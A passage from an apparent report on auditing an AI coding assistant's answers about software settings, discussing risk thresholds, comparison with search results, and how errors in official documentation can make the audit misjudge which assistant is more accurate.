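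| Recently changed settings | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |

The estimated harm from a wrong answer should include colleagues' lost time and harm to customers. A renamed setting in a throwaway script may not need a check, but a certificate setting in a payment system does, even if its name hasn't changed for years. The thresholds in the table apply when nobody would catch the error without a check. If developers already reject 35% of wrong answers, the thresholds rise by about half.

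The team can put the same 200 questions to a search engine, score the page that each developer would rely on, and have developers accept or reject those pages too. This would show whether its developers overtrust the assistant more than search results. The team should also sample settings from code written by agents, since an audit of questions would miss choices that nobody asked about.

### When the documentation is wrong

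The audit treats the documentation as correct, so where the documentation is wrong, it marks a right answer as an error and accepts an answer that repeats the mistake. For example, the AWS page gives `socketTimeout` as the counterpart of the old `timeout`. If the real counterpart is `requestTimeout`, as Context7's description suggests, the audit would still count it as an error.

Suppose the documentation is wrong on 6 of the 200 questions, or 3%, which is close to the rate of unresolved conflicts that Cipollone and colleagues found between official indexes and installed libraries. The current assistant repeats four of these mistakes and answers the other two questions correctly. The company also tests an assistant that answers strictly from the documentation, and it repeats all six mistakes. On the other questions, both assistants make the same 10 errors.

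| | Current assistant | Strictly from documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on the other 194 questions | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers counted as errors | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong answers counted as right | 4 | 6 |
| Error rate in the audit | 6% | 5% |
| True error rate | 7% | 8% |

The new assistant would do better in the audit even though it is wrong more often. The acceptance test would also be misleading, because a developer who correctly rejected `socketTimeout` would seem to have rejected a right answer.

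The team can reduce this problem by testing answers in the installed version of the software. It should test all 12 answers that seemed wrong, which would reveal the two that are right. It also has to test answers that seemed right, because four of those 188 are wrong. A random sample of 30 of them would have only about an even chance of including any of the four.

It is more efficient to look for disagreement between sources. A script can compare the documented names and arguments with those in the installed library, and a person can test answers that conflict with release notes or recent bug reports. A rule to use only documentation would discard this evidence. The bug report about AWS timeouts was wrong about version 3, but another report might be the first sign of an error on the official page.
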